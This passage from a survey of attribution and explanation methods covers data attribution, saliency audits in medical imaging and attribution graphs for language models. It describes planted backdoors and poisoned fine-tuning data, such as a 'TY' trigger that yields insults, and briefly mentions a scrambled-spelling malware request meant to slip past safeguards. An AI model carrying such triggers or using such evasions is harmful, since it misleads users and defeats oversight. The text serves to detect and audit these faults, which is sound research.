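- In another, 5% of the examples had a backdoor, which paired the trigger "TY" at the start of the prompt with an insult in the answer.
- Two smaller datasets each had 100 factual errors among 1,000 examples. One replaced silver's symbol, Ag, with sodium's, and the other replaced Canada with Korea.

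The table shows the percentage of planted examples among the 100 highest-ranked, with the range across the three models. LESS compares weight gradients after correcting for their size.

| Planted fault | Chance | Influence functions | LESS | RepT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5 | 6–23 | 43–56 | 98–100 |
| Backdoor | 5 | 3–5 | 5–10 | 100 |
| Silver to sodium | 10 | 35–43 | 18–23 | 94–98 |
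| Canada to Korea | 10 | 28–39 | 22–26 | 88–92 |

RepT's lead is very large, and it held up when Li and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model and when they fine-tuned all of a smaller model's weights. However, they don't report repeating the experiments with different random seeds.

The planted examples were also easy to recognise from their text. Searching for prompts that begin with "TY" would probably find every backdoored example without using gradients, and harmful requests look quite different from ordinary ones. All six methods that Li and colleagues compared with RepT use gradients, so the study doesn't show whether RepT does better than a text search. Real faults may come from examples that don't resemble the bad output.

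The researchers showed that models fine-tuned on clean data rarely or never displayed the planted behaviour, so the planted examples as a group caused it. But they did not retrain without the examples that RepT ranked highest. RepT's score measures similarity, and an example can resemble the output without having contributed much to it. Retraining without the top 100 examples, and separately without 100 random ones, would test whether the highest-ranked examples caused the behaviour.

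### Tests with the relevant data removed

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used retraining to check which training sentences a model had learned something from. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without any sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For each pattern or fact, they kept the test questions that only the model trained on the full data got right, and counted how many of the ten most influential sentences contained that pattern or fact.

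The results depended heavily on the pattern. In the model trained on all 5.6 billion tokens, up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the pattern for sentences such as "There are few cars". For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", the figure in that model was at most 30%, whereas every sentence found by BM25, an ordinary keyword search method, was relevant. Models trained on less text did significantly better on reflexives. For facts, the figure was at most 35%, though this was better than keyword search. These figures also come from an unusually favourable setup, which ranked sentences by how much more they influenced the correct answer than a wrong one. An engineer investigating an unexpected output may not have a correct and a wrong answer to compare.

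Some of the apparent errors were reasonable. A sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun but could still help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Facts were harder to judge. Removing the sentences that supported them lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, so the models could evidently learn many of them from other text. Sindlinger and colleagues used only one seed and didn't test RepT.

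### Exact gradients that don't transfer

A more exact calculation might fix these problems. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC, which avoids H by differentiating through every training step the model took. They trained small language models on web text and arithmetic, retrained them without random groups of 512-token blocks, and calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss.

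Over a full training run of about 30,000 steps, 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the size of the gradients prevented this, but the correlations were only 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds, which could easily be due to chance. Over stretches of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99. So the gradients can predict the effect of a deletion very well over a short stretch of training, as long as retraining starts from the same saved weights.

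When the researchers changed the seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new ranking of individual blocks had almost no correlation with the old one (between −0.01 and 0.09). But some categories showed the same pattern across runs. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

Deleting a category showed its overall effect more clearly. Without worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems. When the researchers instead deleted the same amount of random data, it solved an average of 148 over three runs. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them partly for the format. Still, it is much safer to conclude that a kind of example matters than that a particular example does.

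### When the model generates its own training data

In reinforcement learning, a language model learns from answers it generated itself. Removing one answer from training changes the model slightly, which changes the answers it generates next. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that an example's influence therefore includes its effect on later training data, which a calculation that keeps the recorded data fixed leaves out.

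Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour in a 1.5-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning, using three seeds. Ranking the training steps by gradient size, without reference to the behaviour, scored 4.2 to 4.5 times chance. On two of the three seeds, this ranking matched or beat the best method that looked for the behaviour. A method could therefore appear to trace a behaviour to its source when it has mostly found the steps with large gradients.

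Only one signal held across all three seeds, a match between the gradient of the trigger tokens and a target gradient from places where the behaviour occurred. The experiment covers one small model and one planted behaviour, but the control is easy to copy. If ranking by gradient size finds the planted examples equally well, the method's success is weak evidence that it can trace a particular behaviour.

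## Case reports and audits of real systems

Heat maps have helped people find real faults as well as the ones that researchers planted in experiments.

### Source tags on horse photographs

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers of PASCAL photographs, a deep neural network and a Fisher vector classifier. A Fisher vector classifier is an older kind of model that summarises small patches of an image as a long list of numbers and applies a linear rule to them. The two recognised horses almost equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

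The network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the other classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed in almost a decade. Test accuracy couldn't expose the problem because the test photographs had tags too.

Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the suspicion by editing photographs. When they erased the tag from a picture of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer barely changed. Adding the tag to a picture of a sports car in a meadow made the Fisher vector classifier label it a horse. These edits are much stronger evidence than the map because they show that adding or removing the tag can change the label.

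The tag was also fairly easy to find. A random sample of ten horse photographs would include at least one photograph with the tag about 89% of the time.

The heat maps behind this success came from LRP, not the input gradient. The same study compared the two methods on networks that play Breakout, a video game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. During training, the networks learned to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall and bounce the ball around behind it. LRP gave the tunnel more weight as this strategy developed, but the input gradient never highlighted it. The gradient was strongest around the ball, correctly showing where a small change in the picture would have changed the predicted score most, but someone relying on it would have missed the new strategy. Some of the researchers had helped to invent LRP, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

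### Sorting heat maps into groups

Looking through thousands of heat maps by eye is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed a method called SpRAy that sorts them automatically. It shrinks the maps to a common size, groups similar ones and presents a few groups for a person to inspect. In the Fisher vector classifier's heat maps for horse images, it found four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright photographs, tags in wide photographs, and hurdles or other riding scenery.

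The researchers then used SpRAy to find a fault in the neural network. The network needed square images, so they had filled the empty borders by repeating the pixels at the edge. In photographs of aeroplanes, this usually produced a strip of plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use the strip as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing how they filled the borders strongly affected its output.

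The researchers had already looked through heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing this problem. The case shows that heat maps can reveal a fault nobody suspected. It also shows that people can miss the evidence when they look at maps one at a time, because a fault that affects many images in the same way is easier to see in a group.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detection

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported that neural networks could accurately detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020) trained their own networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn. Their positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites, and their negative images came from a collection of 112,120 at a single American hospital. Any consistent difference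 between the two collections, such as the style of lettering, therefore predicted the label.

The researchers first saw a problem in an ordinary test, when the networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. Saliency maps then suggested why. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the corners of the image, arrows added for publication, and laterality markers (letters that identify the left or right side of the body).

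The maps came from Expected Gradients, a gradient-based method that averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, in this case training X-rays from patients without COVID-19. Averaging avoids having to pick a single baseline, such as a black image, but the result still depends on which set of images the baselines come from.

To test whether the markers mattered, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image, dividing the predicted odds by about 280, and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, multiplying the odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The reported p-values imply that none of these swaps lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative image's score more.

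The maps had also highlighted the shoulders, which tended to appear higher in the positive images. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners raised the log-odds by 6.57, again more than nearly all the random patches did.

The saliency maps helped locate the shortcuts, but they weren't the only way to find them. The researchers also trained a separate network to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa, and it frequently changed the markers and the image borders. Those changes could have led the researchers to the same experiments.

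Testing a network at another hospital doesn't always reveal a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still do well on the external test. A saliency map might not show this either, because signs of sex may be spread across the image. OSCAR, which compares the suspect network with one trained to predict sex, suits such cases better.

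*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports similar warning signs. Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, while finer gradient maps also highlighted monitor wires, tubes and annotations. The study rightly calls these only possible shortcuts, because the maps of sound networks can also highlight a hospital tag. Comparing the two kinds of map is still useful, because Grad-CAM's coarse maps can hide a thin wire that a finer map would show.

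### How often do heat maps find nothing?

These cases show that explanations can help people find real faults, but not how often they do. A team that finds nothing in its heat maps, or spends a month on a false lead, has less to publish than one that finds a source tag. Five published successes could come from ten attempts or a thousand, so we can't calculate a failure rate from them.

Audits suffer less from this problem because they apply the same tests to every method and report the bad results too. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on two sets of chest X-rays. One set was for pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and the other was for pneumonia. They asked four questions:

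- Does the map highlight the abnormal region?
- Does it change when every layer of the network is random?
- Do two networks with the same architecture, trained from different random starts, produce similar maps?
- Do networks with different architectures produce similar maps?

For the first question, they measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every abnormal pixel ranks above every normal one. For the others they used SSIM. The last column shows the results for networks trained specifically to mark the abnormal region:

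| Test | Best method | Worst method | Dedicated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, pneumothorax | 0.224 | 0.024 | 0.404 |
| Location, pneumonia | 0.519 | 0.160 | 0.596 |
| Same architecture, pneumothorax | 0.643 | 0.176 | 0.976 |
| Same architecture, pneumonia | 0.836 | 0.270 | 0.802 |
| Different architecture, pneumothorax | 0.487 | 0.169 | – |
| Different architecture, pneumonia | 0.754 | 0.184 | – |

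XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients attributions over whole regions of the image, was the best method in every row. It was also the only method that located abnormalities better than a single map made by averaging all the marked regions in the training and validation data. That map scored 0.142 for pneumothorax and 0.465 for pneumonia, although it was the same for every patient and didn't use the classifier.

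Yet XRAI failed the randomisation test on both datasets. A method passed only if its maps from the trained and random networks were less alike than its maps of two different X-rays. XRAI's success at locating abnormalities and its agreement between networks may therefore come partly from the shapes in the picture, so neither proves that it explains the classifier.

Guided Backpropagation passed the randomisation test on both datasets. This is consistent with the finding that it largely ignores the upper layers, because Arun and colleagues based the result on maps made after randomising every layer, and the method does depend on the lower ones. Doctors may not notice the method's limits, as they cite a study in which eye specialists rated its maps highly.

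The comparison with dedicated networks is less fair for stability than for location. Dedicated networks are trained to mark one correct region in each image, so two of them should agree, whereas two classifiers may reach the same diagnosis from different evidence. The dedicated networks' outputs are also mostly blank when the region is small, and two mostly blank images tend to have a high SSIM. Arun and colleagues recommend using a dedicated network for locating disease. This is good advice for a hospital, but such a network can't be used to explain a classifier's mistakes.

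### When a map and a radiologist disagree

Audits of this kind treat the region marked as abnormal as the right answer, but a classifier may not use that region. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, which is air trapped around the lung, by inserting a tube into the chest, and Arun and colleagues point out that much of the tube can lie outside the marked area. If a classifier has learned to recognise the tube, a faithful map will highlight it and score poorly for location. A map that highlighted the trapped air would score better but hide the classifier's reliance on the tube.

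An engineer can find out whether the classifier or the map is at fault by running the classifier again, once with only the tube covered and once with only the marked area covered. If the score falls only when the tube is covered, the map was right and the classifier is at fault. If it falls only when the marked area is covered, the map was wrong. Covering random patches of the same size, as DeGrave and colleagues did, would help rule out the possibility that any alteration has the same effect.

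In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared heat maps from seven methods with radiologists' performance on ten common conditions. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that radiologists consistently did better than all seven. For Grad-CAM, the gap was largest for abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes.

The map's coarse resolution is probably partly responsible for that. If Grad-CAM divides a 224-pixel-wide image into a 7 × 7 grid, each cell is 32 pixels wide. An abnormality 10 pixels across fills about a tenth of a cell, so the map can't trace its outline however well the network recognises it.

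But *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* also found that Grad-CAM located abnormalities better when the model was more confident. This suggests that some of the poor maps came from models that had barely detected the abnormality. Confidence still isn't a safe way to choose which maps to trust, since a marker or a tube in the image can also make a model confident.

*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* found another link between maps and performance, this time for glaucoma, an eye disease. Most maps agreed poorly with the parts of the optic disc that doctors consider important. The exception was glaucoma images from the researchers' own dataset, where the maps usually highlighted the upper and lower parts of the disc, as doctors would expect. On images from other sources, this agreement disappeared and the networks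 were less accurate. The networks may have relied on different evidence there, but the researchers note that saturation can also distort gradient-based maps.

Results can be worse for three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed accurately to its core. The study promoted a rival method that also used a different network, so comparing the two can't show whether a difference comes from the explanation method or the network.

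*Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) reports a more favourable result from a study that recorded where five radiologists looked on chest X-rays. After allowing for the tendency to favour the centre of the image, the researchers found that some maps matched a radiologist's gaze as well as another radiologist's gaze did. Perfect agreement with any one expert is therefore too strict a standard. But radiologists look at many places that turn out to be normal, so a match with their gaze doesn't show that the network used the same evidence.

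### Attribution graphs for language models

A heat map shows which parts of an input mattered, but not the steps between input and output. In safety work, those steps can be the main interest, for example when a model refuses a request or makes up a fact. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced attribution graphs to show some of the steps behind a single token of a language model's answer. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, build a graph in four stages:

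1. They train a simpler set of components to imitate the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. These components express the model's activity as millions of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of them match a recognisable idea, such as "say a sport".
2. For the prompt under study, they add corrections for whatever the imitation got wrong. They also fix the attention weights at the values they had in the original model. The result is a replacement model that gives exactly the same output for this prompt.
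3. They use gradients to calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.
4. They remove the less important features and links. This typically leaves about a tenth of the features and corrections while losing only about 20% of the explained behaviour.

If aₛ is the activation of a source feature and hₜ is the total input to a later feature, the link between them is

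link(s → t) = aₛ × ∂hₜ/∂aₛ

This is gradient times input without its usual errors, because hₜ is a plain weighted sum once the attention weights and the other nonlinear steps between the two features are fixed. Suppose hₜ = 2a₁ − a₂ + 0.5, where the 0.5 is a correction, and the activations are a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1. The links are then 6 and −1, and with the correction they add up to exactly 5.5, the value of hₜ.

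Attribution patching can be wrong because it uses the slope at a single point to approximate a curved function. An attribution graph avoids this problem by describing a linearized version of the model, but that version may work differently from the original. Corrections make its outputs match the original's by construction, so the match is no evidence that the two models reach their answers in the same way. Without the corrections, the best imitation of an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original for only half of a varied set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones.

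### Checking the graph against the original model

Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features inside the original model. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph contains one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the answer. When the researchers reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened, the size estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95.

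This is good evidence for separate paths, so the graph was right about the broad structure, but it did not predict the exact answer. The results don't fit a rule of adding the remaining digit to itself. That rule would explain 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but reversing the features for 9 gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 would have given 92.

More general tests also gave mixed results. The strength of a connection between two features in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much removing the first feature affected the second. When the researchers made the same change in the replacement model and the original model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. A claim about two nearby features is therefore safer than a claim about a long chain of steps.

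The case studies were also easier to confirm than they might appear, because the researchers usually tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. They kept the attention weights fixed during these interventions, so the tests couldn't detect effects that depend on a change in attention. An auditor could repeat an intervention with the attention weights free to change to see whether the conclusion still holds.

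### Where the graphs miss the explanation

Holding the attention weights fixed can leave the most important step out of the graph. In one example, a passage mentions "Aunt Sally", and when "Aunt" appears again later, the model correctly predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed, but not that the model attended to it because "Aunt" came before it.

Suppose the earlier "Sally" receives 90% of the attention and carries a value of 10, so it contributes 9. Without the matching "Aunt", it would receive 10% of the attention and contribute 1. The graph assigns the full 9 to "Sally" and none of it to "Aunt", even though "Aunt" directed the attention there. The graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War had the same problem. It showed that the model chose answer B because it had marked B as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as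 the right year.

When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, the model refused, but the graph for the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of unexplained corrections. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the imitation did badly because the prompt was so unusual. Auditors may be especially interested in unusual prompts, since people use them to get around a model's safeguards.

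The other failure is that the graph shows only active features, so it can miss errors caused by a feature being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which features for familiar names suppress. If they are suppressed by mistake, the model may invent an answer, and the graph leaves out the features that should have prevented it. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This comparison works well if an auditor already suspects that familiarity matters, but it helps less in finding a cause she hasn't thought of.

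Ameisen and colleagues mostly chose examples in which attention wasn't the crucial step, and they acknowledge finding many others where it was and the graphs were essentially useless. We therefore can't tell from their successes how often a graph would help in a safety audit. The tools released with Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) let outside researchers build graphs for popular open-weight models, so they could measure this themselves. They could train a model to have a hidden behaviour, then ask one group of auditors to find it with attribution graphs and another to find it by writing prompts and searching the training data. Both groups would need to be given the same amount of time, because even a simplified graph can take a lot of effort to understand.

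As with saliency maps and trojans, the auditors with graphs would still need to find an input that triggers the hidden behaviour.
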